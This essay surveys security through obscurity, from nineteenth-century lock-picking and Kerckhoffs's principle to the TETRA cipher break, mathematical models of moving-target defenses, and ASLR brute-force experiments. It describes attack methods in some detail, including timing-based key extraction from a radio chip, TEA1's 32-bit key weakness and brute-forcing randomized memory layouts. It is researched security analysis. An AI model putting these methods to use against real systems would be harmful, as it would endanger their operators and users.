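# Does obscuring a defense buy lasting security or only delay adaptive attackers?

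## Secret designs, secret keys and the difference between delay and lasting security

Security through obscurity means protecting a system by keeping attackers ignorant of its design or construction. Antivirus companies hide their detection rules, game publishers scramble a program's code to slow down pirates, and AI companies withhold the details of their safety filters, the checks that block harmful requests to a model. Operating systems do something closely related when they load programs at random positions in memory. People still rely on obscurity, although security textbooks have warned against doing so since at least 1991.

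The disagreement is about how long obscurity protects a system. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defense and changes the attack to fit it, and will sooner or later discover some of what the defender hid. The protection then ends unless it depends on something besides secrecy. Engineers were already arguing about this in the nineteenth century, over door locks and military telegrams.

### Locks and telegrams

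In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, who was in London representing an American lock company, picked two locks that the British public believed were unpickable. He opened Chubb's detector lock within half an hour. According to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), he needed 51 hours over 16 days to pick the Bramah company's lock, which had stood in a shop window for decades beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Some journalists declined to explain the method for fear of training burglars.

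Hobbs and Dodd answered critics in their 1853 book, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, adding that rogues already know more about it than honest people could teach them. They argued that since the dishonest will be the first to exploit a weak lock, hiding the weakness keeps only the owner from knowing about it. They also argued that open discussion pushes inventors to make better locks.

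Later events supported the point about inventors better than the point about rogues. Locksmiths filed many patents in the 1850s, several of them for false notches and revolving guards that would frustrate Hobbs's technique. But the safe-maker George Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, noted that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the technique nearly twenty years earlier, and that "very few people did know, fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". Price made numerous enquiries and could not find a thief who had picked a good modern lock. Burglars had easier ways in. In the Cornhill robbery of 1865, Churchill relates, the thieves left the lock of a jeweller's safe alone, hammered metal wedges into the frame and wrenched the door open. This is circumvention, an attack that does not depend on the hidden part of the defense, so a secret lock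 design gives no more protection against it than a published one.

Army ciphers raised the same problem with a more diligent enemy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for them, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in English in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The next, which gets less attention, is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it easily. What people now call Kerckhoffs's principle combines the two ideas. A system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Designers can follow this principle without publishing their designs, as long as they assume that the enemy has a copy.

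Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, built the mathematics of ciphers on the same assumption in 1949. Its short form, "the enemy knows the system", is known as Shannon's maxim. Real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and one of Shannon's two replies to this objection in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* was that uncertainty about the system amounts to a little more key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three equally likely types of cipher produced a message, that adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the entropy, the amount of uncertainty the codebreaker faces (N bits means 2 to the power N equally likely possibilities). By comparison, the key of even a schoolroom substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible values, or about 88 bits. A large number of keys does not make a cipher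 good, though. Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of intercepted English are enough to determine the solution to a substitution cipher of this kind.

Shannon's other reply covered a brand-new design, to which the enemy could not assign any probability in advance. In that case, he wrote, "one must expect his system to be found out eventually."

### Three kinds of secret on one door

People use the word "obscurity" for at least three things, and the front door of a holiday cottage can illustrate all of them. The first is a secret design. For example, the owner might fit a concealed catch behind a loose brick and tell only the guests. If one guest tells other people about the catch, it no longer protects the cottage, and the owner has to call a builder to replace it.

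Suppose the owner instead buys an ordinary keypad lock, whose workings anyone can look up, and picks a four-digit code. The code is a secret key, one of 10,000 possibilities, or about 13 bits. If it leaks, the owner can set a new one in a minute. Computer scientist Ed Felten gave another reason to prefer keys in a 2008 comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a blog post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research center. A defender can calculate exactly how likely an attacker is to guess a random key and decide whether that risk is acceptable, but nobody can calculate how likely a burglar is to think of the brick.

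The owner might also change the code every Monday, even if nobody seems to have leaked it. Renewing a secret on a schedule limits the damage from leaks the owner never hears about. If a burglar reads the code over a guest's shoulder on Tuesday, it won't work the following week, though it will still work that night. Neither the brick nor the code stops a burglar who breaks the kitchen window, whereas a stout door and barred windows would protect the cottage even if the owner published the plans.

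### Three positions on hiding a design

Cryptographers usually hold that a secret design only postpones failure and discourages repair in the meantime. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted a set of secret ciphers from a police radio, and in *All cops are broadcasting* they conclude that keeping ciphers confidential while shipping them in millions of devices "is a strategy that eventually collapses". They also argue, as Hobbs did about locks, that secrecy hinders repair. Confidentiality agreements bind academics and honest manufacturers but not spies, who can steal the documents or take a radio apart, so the flaws stay in place while the wrong people use them.

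Gene Spafford, who wrote the CERIAS post, helped popularize the slogan "no security through obscurity" around 1990 and thinks people now misapply it. A defender wants to increase the work factor, meaning the effort an attack takes, and to have a better chance of noticing an attack under way. Hiding a design helps somewhat with both, because the attacker has to work out the design using probes, which are attempts made to learn about the defense, and an alert defender can spot them. Spafford says that most current systems run on obscurity "and it works!", since a flaw that no attacker has discovered does no harm.

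Spafford gives passwords as one example of obscurity, but a password is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense and is easy to replace, so its usefulness is no argument for hiding a design. Spafford also concedes that an owner who tries to keep a discovered flaw secret indefinitely will fail against determined opponents, and that vendors should not depend on secrecy as their primary protection. The remaining claim is that hiding the design is a legitimate extra layer on a system that is already robust.

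The cryptographers and Spafford therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both expect a secret design to become public, and neither would make a system's security depend on its secrecy. They disagree about whether, until then, secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders the people who would have found and fixed the flaws.

Another position is that every secret leaks, so defenders should rely on speed. In a 2009 comment under Spafford's post, an anonymous programmer said their team obfuscated its code, rewriting it so that it did the same thing but was hard to read. The team did not expect this to stop a determined hacker, but the programmer argued that if you delay your opponents long enough, "you win time to change the game again". Engineers call the systematic version moving-target defense, in which the system keeps changing some property so that what an attacker has learned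 goes out of date. If the defender always changes things faster than the attacker learns them, the successive delays add up to permanent protection. That is a demanding condition, and only measuring both speeds can show whether a defender meets it.

### Telling delay from lasting security

Four measurements do most of the work in judging a defense of any of these kinds.

- How long does it stand before someone first breaks it?
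- What does each break cost in money, skill or computing time, counting the later breaks as well as the first?
- Does one break serve many attackers, or must each of them start afresh?
- How long does the defender take to restore protection?

A defense gives lasting security if attackers who know everything except the current secret still lack the resources to break it, or if the defender reliably restores protection before a break has done much harm. It gives only delay if the first break takes a lot of effort but anyone can then repeat it easily, and repair takes longer than the attackers need. Delay can still be worthwhile when what the defense protects loses its value quickly.

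The time to the first break is the best of the four for advertising a defense, but the least informative on its own. A hidden catch may go unnoticed for thirty years because it is ingenious or because nobody wanted to rob the cottage.

Published ciphers can become outdated, as secret ones can, so even lasting security may not be permanent. On 3 December 2026, Brumfiel and McLaughlin (2026) reported in *NSA and AI companies say data encryption is at risk* that the US National Security Agency and several companies had issued urgent warnings that cryptography needs upgrading. It was still unclear what had prompted the warnings.

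### TETRA, a cipher family kept secret for 25 years

TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s. Police forces, ambulance services and armies use it in more than 100 countries, as do operators of pipelines, railways and power grids. ETSI, the European standards institute behind it, published most of the specification but disclosed the ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. According to Crypto Museum, a Philips subsidiary in Eindhoven developed TEA1, the version for general commercial use, in 1996 and 1997.

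Meijer and colleagues, who run the consultancy Midnight Blue, ended the secrecy by extracting the ciphers from an off-the-shelf Motorola radio. They found a bug in its serial command interface that let them run their own code on the main processor, and from there they overwrote the unprotected memory of a second chip, the signal processor. The ciphers sat in an encrypted module that only a walled-off part of that chip could unlock. The team repeatedly fed it junk data, clearing selected parts of its fast memory each time, and worked out the decryption key from tiny differences in the chip's response time. They told ETSI about the flaws in early 2022 and the public in July 2023.

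TEA1 has an advertised key length of 80 bits, but the cipher compresses the key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, some 280 trillion times fewer than 80 bits would allow, and a regular laptop finds the right one in about a minute. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee, explained in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that export controls had required the reduction, and he thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. The researchers responded by running their attack on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum. Murgatroyd defended obscurity in principle, saying it is "also a way of maintaining security".

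The team recovered TEA2 and TEA3 by the same method as TEA1 but found no serious weakness in either. Exposing those two designs did little harm beyond ending their secrecy, whereas TEA1's security had depended on nobody examining its design.

TETRA relies on scheduled renewal too. The counter that keeps each transmission's encryption distinct starts to repeat after about 23 days, so operators should change keys at least that often. This doesn't protect TEA1, because an attacker can break a key in one minute and the key may stay in use for 23 days. For the other ciphers, the researchers found an attack that works between key changes. TETRA radios take the time from an unauthenticated broadcast, so a false base station can turn a radio's clock back and make it reuse old encryption while the same key is still in force.

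Anyone could have found this clock flaw in the public documents, but Meijer and colleagues speculate that the secrecy of the ciphers discouraged researchers from looking at TETRA at all. Murgatroyd replied to similar criticism by pointing out that, except for TEA1, the flaws were in the open part of the standard. That is true, and it shows that publishing a document doesn't fix its flaws unless someone reads it closely, but it is a weak argument for keeping the rest secret.

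TETRA's first public break came after about 25 years, but the first private break may have come far sooner. Murgatroyd said that government authorities had helped to design the ciphers, so some people knew of TEA1's weakness from the start. ETSI knew of no attacks on working networks, but eavesdropping on TEA1 is passive, so operators would not notice it, and an intelligence agency would be unlikely to announce it. Spafford hoped to catch attackers as they probe, but the researchers probed their own radio, where no network operator could see them. Anyone who can buy a copy of a defense can test it unobserved in the same way. The first break took rare skill. After that, an attack took only a minute of computing, and because the team published working code for the ciphers, others did not have to repeat the original work.

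Restoring protection has been slow. ETSI began work on replacements in 2019, before the researchers came forward, and in October 2022 it presented the new ciphers as good for at least 20 years (ETSI, 2022). In 2023 Murgatroyd conceded that customers with existing equipment did not yet have the fixes. On the strong recommendation of governments, ETSI planned to keep the new ciphers secret too, until criticism from customers and some of its own members forced a vote. In October 2023 the committee agreed to publish all the ciphers, old and new. ETSI (2023) gave a reason close to Hobbs's, that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

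Fourteen months after the vote, the Midnight Blue team presented a practical attack on TEA7, the replacement for TEA1, in a talk hosted by C3VOC, the video team of Germany's Chaos Computer Club. TEA7 takes a 192-bit key but delivers only 56 bits of security. An attacker still has about 17 million times as many possibilities to search as with TEA1. For users stuck with TEA1, ETSI (2023) had recommended adding a separate layer of end-to-end encryption, which outsiders could seldom obtain for review. In August 2025, the same team announced that it had found vulnerabilities in that encryption too, as Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reported.

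## Mathematical models of hidden and changing defenses

Changing a cottage's door code every Monday will stop a burglar who needs two weeks to learn it, but will hardly trouble one who needs an afternoon. The change also does more against a burglar who can learn the code gradually. If the keypad clicks whenever a digit is right, the burglar can find the four digits one at a time, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Changing the code halfway through makes the digits already found useless, whereas a burglar who has only been guessing whole codes loses very little.

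Some mathematical models make these comparisons exact. Others address whether a defender should hide a design at all, and their conclusions depend much more on their assumptions.

### A program with a secret key

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) models a contest between an attacker and the operator of a service such as a web server. The service has a flaw known to the attacker but not to the operator. Before starting the service, the operator uses a random key to transform the program. Ordinary users notice no difference, but an attack written for the original program fails.

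The most common transformation is address space layout randomization, or ASLR, which loads parts of a program at random positions in memory. An attack that jumps to a particular address then lands in the wrong place, and the program usually crashes. Another is instruction set randomization, which scrambles the program's machine instructions with the key. The computer unscrambles each instruction before running it, so code that an attacker injects without first scrambling it turns into nonsense.

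The attacker sends probes, builds an attack from what they reveal and launches it. A static defense uses the same key for as long as the service runs. A moving-target defense re-randomizes, meaning it replaces the key from time to time, and an attack fails if the key changes before the attack finishes. Evans and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes and worked out how much protection re-randomization adds against each.

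**Circumvention** bypasses the key. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker strings together fragments of the program's own code, so scrambling the instruction set doesn't stop the attack. An attacker who types database commands into a badly written web form exploits the application's logic, which works wherever the program sits in memory. Changing the key every second would stop neither attack, just as changing the lock every morning would not have stopped the Cornhill thieves, who used wedges.

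**Deputy attacks** use the defense's own code. The running program often contains both the key and the code that applies it. If an attacker can make that code transform the malicious input, the input will match whatever key is in use, so changing the key won't stop the attack. A related attack on ASLR overwrites only the last part of an address already stored in memory. This leaves the random part unchanged, so the attacker needs to know only how far the target is from the original address.

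**Brute force** means guessing the whole key. Against a fixed key, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and will search about half of the possibilities on average. If the operator changes the key after every guess, earlier guesses rule nothing out, and the average rises to the full number of possibilities. For a 16-bit key, the average goes from about 32,768 guesses to 65,536, and no schedule of changes can raise it further. Laboratory attackers have found a 16-bit ASLR secret in under four minutes on average, so doubling the number of guesses adds little protection.

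Attackers can also shrink the search by putting 127 do-nothing instructions in front of their malicious code. A jump to any of 128 places will then work, which cuts the search by up to 7 bits. The operator can add back at most one bit by re-randomizing.

**Probing attacks** obtain the secret from the program. A faulty server may return part of its memory, including a randomized address. Software can automatically build the attack from that address, so the operator has about two network round trips to change the key. Evans and colleagues thought changing it that quickly would add too much overhead for most services.

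**Incremental attacks** obtain the secret in pieces, and these are the ones against which re-randomization can help a great deal.

### Learning a secret piece by piece

A four-byte key has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. But if an attacker can test one byte at a time and see when it is right, each byte has only 256 values to try, so finding the whole key takes at most 1,024 probes and 514 on average. Researchers had already devised such an attack on instruction set randomization. In one version, a correct guess sent the server into an endless loop, while a wrong one usually crashed it.

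To see what changing the key does, we need the probability that the attacker finishes within *m* probes. Let the key have *b* fragments with *s* possible values each. The attacker is equally likely to find the right value of a fragment on any probe of that fragment from the first to the *s*-th, so the whole attack can unfold in *s*ᵇ equally likely ways.

To count the ones that finish in time, imagine *m* probes in a row and mark the *b* probes that succeed. The marks determine how long each search took, so every choice of marks corresponds to exactly one way of finishing. There are C(*m*, *b*) such choices, the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *m*. Provided *m* is no larger than *s*, the probability is therefore

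P(*m*) = C(*m*, *b*) / *s*ᵇ

With a new key every 100 probes, this is C(100, 4) / 256⁴, or 3,921,225 / 4,294,967,296, so the attacker has about a 0.09% chance of finishing before the key changes. Each change erases the attacker's progress, so the chance of at least one success in *j* intervals is 1 − (1 − P(*m*))ʲ. The table applies these formulas to several schedules.

| New key after | Chance of success per key | Chance within 1,024 probes | Probes for a 50% chance |
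|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain, given time | 100% | about 514 |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 0.91% | about 76,000 |
| 50 probes | 1 in 18,600 | 0.11% | about 646,000 |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 0.012% | about 5.9 million |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 16.8 million | about 11.9 billion |

Halving the interval between key changes from 100 probes to 50 makes the attacker's task more than eight times as long, because the attacker must guess all four bytes under the same key. At four probes per key, every guess must be right the first time, so testing single bytes is no better than guessing the whole key at once.

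Evans and colleagues considered changing keys every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, since the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. At 100 probes per key, reaching 90% takes about 252,000 probes. Whether that is soon depends on how fast the attacker can send them. The same researchers had found they could replace instruction-scrambling keys every tenth of a second while slowing the program by an average of 14%. On that schedule, an attacker who sends 1,000 probes a second gets 100 per key and has a 50% chance of success within 76 seconds, while one who sends 40 a second gets four per key and needs more than nine years to reach the same chance.

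The operator can't reliably count hostile probes but can limit how many can be made in a given interval. The operator can also change the key after every crash, because wrong guesses usually crash the program. This would stop working if somebody invented a probe that doesn't cause a crash.

An advantage of random keys over hidden designs is that attackers learn little about the keys from testing that the defender can't observe. Someone who buys the same server software can study its flaws at leisure, but that copy will have a different key, so the attacker has to send at least some probes to the real target.

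Evans and colleagues also described ways to get more protection from randomization than frequent changes can provide, such as combining defenses so that the attacker must break them together. If an attacker can test a byte of the instruction key only after guessing a 24-bit memory address, the attacker must guess all 32 bits at once. The combination gives no extra protection against return-oriented programming, which doesn't need the instruction key.

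Another defense is to run two copies of the server whose memory addresses do not overlap, send every input to both and watch for differences. An address that an attacker injects can be valid in only one of them. This defense does not rely on a secret, so attackers have nothing to guess or probe for. They can still circumvent it, and the operator has to process every request twice.

### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

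Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014) proposed three conditions for an effective moving-target defense in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*. They divide the parts of a system that an attacker could use into a moving part (D) and a static part (S). Their definitions use entropy (H) and mutual information (I), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Coverage requires that the static part of a system, S, reveal nothing about the present state of the moving part, D, so that I(D; S) = 0, and that an attacker can't succeed using S alone. Hobson and colleagues rejected the more obvious measure, the percentage of the system that moves. If half of a system moves but the other half reveals the moving half's position, the movement is useless. Similarly, if only a tenth of a company's data matters, a defense that protects 50% of the data and one that protects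 80% may both miss that tenth.

A defense is unpredictable only if H(D) is large enough to give the attacker too many possibilities to guess. In the 64-bit Linux systems of 2014, ASLR gave shared libraries 28 bits of entropy but the heap, a region of working memory, only 13 bits, or 8,192 positions. Libraries also sat at fixed distances from one another, so an attacker who located one could locate them all. The movement must also be random, because a patient attacker will eventually learn to predict a deterministic pattern, as Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*.

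Timeliness requires that I(D at time t₀ + T; D at time τ) = 0 for every τ up to t₀, where t₀ is the time of the attacker's last observation and T is the time needed to carry out the attack. This means that everything the attacker has seen must be useless by the time the attack lands. Moving the defense often doesn't guarantee this, since moving it every second is too slow if the attack takes half a second.

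A defense can meet one condition very well and fail another. For example, a compiler can insert do-nothing instructions at random places in a program so that every user gets a different version. Even a program of 1,000 instructions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or 1,000 bits of entropy. But if users receive a new version only when they update, an attacker who has studied one person's copy can use that knowledge until the next update.

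These conditions match the attack classes of Evans and colleagues fairly well. Circumvention exploits missing coverage, brute force exploits low entropy, and probing and incremental attacks exploit poor timing. Deputy attacks fit best under coverage, because the attacker exploits static code that can access the key.

Hobson and colleagues considered poor timing the greatest flaw in the defenses they had seen. Designers often added a timer without connecting it to anything an attacker would do. But the researchers' definition of good timing is hard to apply because an operator seldom knows when an attacker is watching. They also conceded that nobody had yet developed good ways to measure any of the three properties in practice.

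The definition is also very strict. A four-byte key that changes every 100 probes fails the timeliness test because an attacker who finishes guessing the key early can use it for the rest of the interval. Yet this schedule multiplies the attacker's work by nearly 150, as the table shows. The conditions are useful for finding holes in a defense, but less useful for deciding whether an imperfect defense is worth having.

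### More configurations, more flaws

All of this assumes that movement at worst does nothing. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, a 2015 analysis from Sandia National Laboratories, found settings at which it helps the attacker. They considered a server that rotates among several configurations, such as different operating systems. The attacker wants to stay inside for a certain time and has to plant malicious software again after each reset. Their formula for the attacker's chance of success is

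a = (1 − (1 − e)ᵒ) × (1 − p)ⁱ, where i = (c / h) × (o / 2)

The first factor is the chance that the attacker has a working exploit for at least one of the *o* configurations, where *e* is the chance for any single one. The second is the chance of planting the software *i* times without detection, where *p* is the chance that the defender catches each attempt. The operation lasts for time *c*, and the server changes configuration after every interval *h*.

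Suppose an attacker wants 24 hours of access to a server that changes hourly, and has a 10% chance of having an exploit for any given configuration and a 1% risk of detection each time. The formula gives the attacker an 8.9% chance of success with one configuration and 22.7% with six, because the attacker is more likely to have an exploit for at least one of the six. The defender needs at least 19 configurations to bring the chance back below 8.9%, and few organizations would maintain that many versions of a server.

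The initial rise in the attacker's chance of success is plausible because each additional operating system brings its own flaws, whereas every position in memory is as sound as any other. The later fall depends on the more doubtful assumption that the number of times the attacker must plant the software grows in proportion to the number of configurations. If the attacker had to plant it only once for each hour of access, each added configuration would raise the chance of success.

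Anderson and Mitchell checked the formula against a second model, which gave almost identical results. Both models rely on this assumption, however, so their agreement does not test it.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Replacing a random key takes a fraction of a second, while replacing the TETRA ciphers took years. A defender who hides a design therefore can't count on changing it whenever it leaks, and has to ask whether to hide it at all. Publishing a design helps attackers find flaws, but it also helps honest people find and fix them.

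The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that these effects can cancel exactly. He first presented the argument in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. It starts from the observation that testers of large programs find the easy bugs early and are left with the hard ones, so reliability improves slowly. After an amount of testing *t*, the chance that the next test finds a bug is roughly K / t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start.

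Now suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker's next attempt is then λ times less likely to hit any particular bug, but all the earlier testing was also λ times less effective, so more bugs are left. The two factors of λ cancel, and the chance of failure is K / t whether the system is open or closed.

A vendor could let its own staff test with the source code and make everyone else work without it. The vendor would gain a factor of λ at first. Anderson thought this gain would soon fade for a large commercial product, which might have dozens of internal testers and tens of thousands of outside ones. Even if the insiders were 100 times as effective, the outsiders would soon have done most of the testing.

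The argument assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson expected real systems to break these assumptions, and offered the result as a way to identify which differences matter. Several of the differences he listed are directly relevant to obscurity.

- Vendors are slow to fix things. IBM, according to one study, fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Publication then helps attackers immediately and defenders only later.
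- Bugs can be related. Banks used obscure cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more.
- Attackers need only one bug. Imagine a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular one.

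The last example weakens the case for openness, since public scrutiny would remove too few bugs to matter. Eric Rescorla concluded that disclosing and fixing flaws might even do net harm, because it barely improves the patched systems and makes the unpatched ones trivial to attack. The PIN processors strengthen the case for openness. They went two decades without a known attack because they received little attention, and their protection collapsed once people started looking.

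TETRA differs from the model in the same way. Anderson models secrecy as making each hour of testing less productive. If Meijer and colleagues are right that secrecy kept researchers away from TETRA altogether, it also reduced the number of hours spent testing.

### Who examines a closed system

In Anderson's model, testers and attackers find bugs at random. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, instead let hackers choose where to look. In their simplest model, two hackers choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs *k*. Each hacker is either well-meaning and will report a flaw, or malicious and will exploit it. Skill has the same distribution in both groups, but malicious hackers gain more from finding a flaw, because selling or exploiting one usually pays far better than reporting it.

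A hacker will choose the closed system over the open one if the increase in their chance of being first to find a flaw, multiplied by the reward, exceeds *k*, the cost of examining the closed system. Suppose that cost is $10,000, and that a flaw is worth $20,000 to a well-meaning hacker and $100,000 to a malicious one. The well-meaning hacker then needs the chance to be more than 50 percentage points higher than on the open system, while the malicious one needs it to be more than 10 points higher. If the increase is 30 points, only the malicious hacker will choose the closed system.

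Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, when no hacker could do better by switching, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system than in the open one. They extend the model to many hackers and many systems of different value, and show that with enough hackers, the same result holds between every closed system and every open one. The number of hackers need not be huge, because if an average of five independently choose a system, the chance that nobody looks at it is below 0.7%.

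The two-hacker model has an exception. If examining the closed system costs more than half of what a malicious hacker could gain, both hackers may stay with the open system. Hiding a design can therefore protect a system when examining it costs too much relative to the system's value. Spafford made a similar point about raising an attacker's work factor.

The general proof also requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free. A greater limitation for judging delay is that the theorems cover who finds a flaw first, not when. If criminals find the flaw in a closed system after ten years and in an open one after six months, the closed system may have served its owner better.

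The model also ends at discovery and assumes that reported flaws get fixed. Park and Park observe that AI tools now find flaws faster than human developers can check and repair them, creating a growing backlog. They suggest that this could discourage well-meaning hackers from reporting flaws and so strengthen their result. But an honest person's discovery also does less good than the model assumes if the report sits in a backlog.

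### How much each attack teaches

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, law professor Peter Swire (2001) examines disclosure by considering how attackers behave over time. He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but a trespasser who survives will walk around it next time and may tell others or post its location on the internet.

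How long the pit stays useful therefore depends on how often people attack, how much they learn from each attack, and whether they share what they learn. Computer defenses tend to do badly on all three, because attackers can try a firewall or a packaged program over and over, learn from each attempt, and pass on what they find to a large community. Swire concluded that hiding a design usually helps less in computer security than in physical security.

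Some secrets survive repeated attacks. A burglar who falls into a pit has discovered it, but may walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. The camera stays hidden as long as the owner is careful about how the pictures are used. The owner can also fill in old pits and dig new ones at unpredictable times, so that every attack is like a first attack. This is called a moving-target defense, and the calculations about changing keys apply to it.

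Swire (2004) published a fuller version in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. A post on Shostack + Friends Blog that year praised the model but called it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. The post also warned that how much an attacker learns from each attack is hard to estimate, and that errors in the estimate matter.

How long a hidden trap stays secret depends heavily on the chance that each attack exposes it. Suppose this chance is fixed and attackers share everything they learn. If the chance is 1%, the trap has even odds of staying secret for 69 attacks. At 5%, it has even odds of lasting between 13 and 14 attacks, and at 20%, about three. A defender who assumes 1% when the true chance is 20% will overestimate the number of attacks by a factor of more than 20.

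The number of attacks is just as hard to know. On a public mailing list, Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, objected to Swire's comparison of computers with physical property. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked, noting that people do know whether someone has stolen their chair. A defender who can't see the attacks can't tell how much of the secret is left, and unobserved testing by attackers makes this worse.

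Even a defender who could estimate all this might have other reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's model, separates the goal of stopping attackers from the goal of staying ahead of competitors. A vendor can have a good commercial reason to hide a design even when hiding it doesn't improve security.

### Security as a game of incomplete information

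Swire's defender mostly waits for attacks. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asked what happens when defenders study attackers as closely as attackers study them. In game theory, players in a game of imperfect information know what kind of opponent they face but not which cards the opponent holds. In a game of incomplete information, they don't know the kind of opponent either. A lock's mechanism corresponds to the kind of opponent, and its key to the cards. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic argued that security is a game of incomplete information, so defenders can gain by learning about attackers and obscuring their own systems.

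He illustrated this with a game between two players who hold territories with borders of equal length and have equal forces to spread along them. The defender needs enough territory to store a valuable asset. Each player can see anything that moves between points they control. If the defender forms a tight circle, the attacker can surround it, see where the defense is thin and push there. The defender detects each push only after the border has moved.

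A cleverer defender gives up a little ground as bait. When the attacker moves in and becomes visible, the defender can predict the attacker's next moves and gradually contain the intrusion. This reverses the usual disadvantage of defense, which is having to guard every entrance, because an intruder who is already inside can be exposed by a single trace.

In Pavlovic's game, the defender wins in the long run if it starts with enough territory. Pavlovic called the game a toy model and acknowledged that its attacker accepts every bait, which real attackers do not. An attacker who tests a private copy of the system never enters the territory that the defender can see. The game is also better evidence for watching attackers than for hiding designs, and a defender can do the first without the second, just as a bank can publish the design of its vault and still install cameras.

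Pavlovic's other proposal concerns how hard an attack is to invent, which he called its logical complexity, rather than how hard it is to run. He imagined a system that anyone could break with an easily run program, but any such attack would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of computing that was still unproved in 2011. He joked that such a system could safely protect a million dollars, because a thief would leave behind a proof worth a million-dollar prize.

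He assumed that the attacker can read the system's code, because programs are hard to disguise and reverse engineering usually succeeds. The defense therefore relies on nobody having thought of the attack, not on a secret design.

Pavlovic defined this difficulty as the running time of the shortest program that turns a description of the system into an attack. There is no general method for computing it, so Felten's objection to the loose brick applies here too. The difficulty also protects the system only until one attacker succeeds, because the next can run the same program.

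## Controlled experiments on randomized memory, obfuscated code and decoys

The formulas for changing keys use numbers that must be measured, such as how many guesses an attacker can make per second. In a controlled experiment, researchers set up the defense themselves, let people or programs attack it, and time or score the attacks. They can also vary one thing at a time, including whether the attackers know the defense is there.

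### Why attackers need addresses

ASLR, which loads parts of a program at random addresses, protects against attacks that exploit careless handling of memory. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program might set aside 64 bytes for input and then copy in something longer without checking its length. The extra input spills into neighboring memory, which may contain the address where the program should continue after its current task. Attackers who overwrite that address can choose what the computer runs next.

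At first, attackers used this to run code they had put in the input. Operating systems now prevent that by making each region of memory either writable or executable, but not both. Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. Almost every Unix program, for example, loads a standard library that includes a function for running commands. To use the function, an attacker has to know its address.

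Before ASLR, as Hobson and colleagues explain, the parts of a program's code useful to attackers sat at the same addresses on every machine. Attackers could find those addresses by studying their own copy, and one attack would then work everywhere. With ASLR, studying one copy no longer reveals the layout of the others. The PaX project first implemented the technique, for Linux, in 2000, according to Evans and colleagues.

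### Guessing a 16-bit layout

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long PaX could protect an Apache web server. On the 32-bit computers of the time, PaX could vary only 16 of the 32 bits in a library's address, which gave 65,536 possible positions. The lowest 12 bits were fixed because the computer handles memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and PaX left the top four alone so that programs had room for large blocks of data.

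The current version of Apache had no known suitable flaw, so Shacham and colleagues added one modeled on a flaw in an Oracle product. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection. Apache then started a replacement with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that guess and try another. Earlier attacks also had to locate a second region of memory, which PaX randomized separately, so the search could reach 40 bits. The researchers avoided the second guess by using an address the server had left in memory.

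In ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, with a range of 29 to 810. Such a search needs 32,768 guesses on average, so the attacker was making about 150 a second.

In a Dailydave mailing list post titled *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, Brad objected that this speed depended on Apache allowing 150 simultaneous connections, which other server programs would not. Shacham and colleagues had used Apache's default setting, but the objection is a fair warning against applying the figure to every server. Even with slower guessing, 16-bit randomization would still be weak. A server that allowed a tenth as many guesses per second would have lasted 36 minutes on average.

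The attack also causes thousands of crashes, which a defender could notice, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much. An administrator would need more than 216 seconds to work out what was happening. A program that shut the server down after a crash would let attackers easily take a website offline. If the program instead tolerated up to nine crashes a minute, a patient attacker could guess at that rate and succeed in about two and a half days on average.

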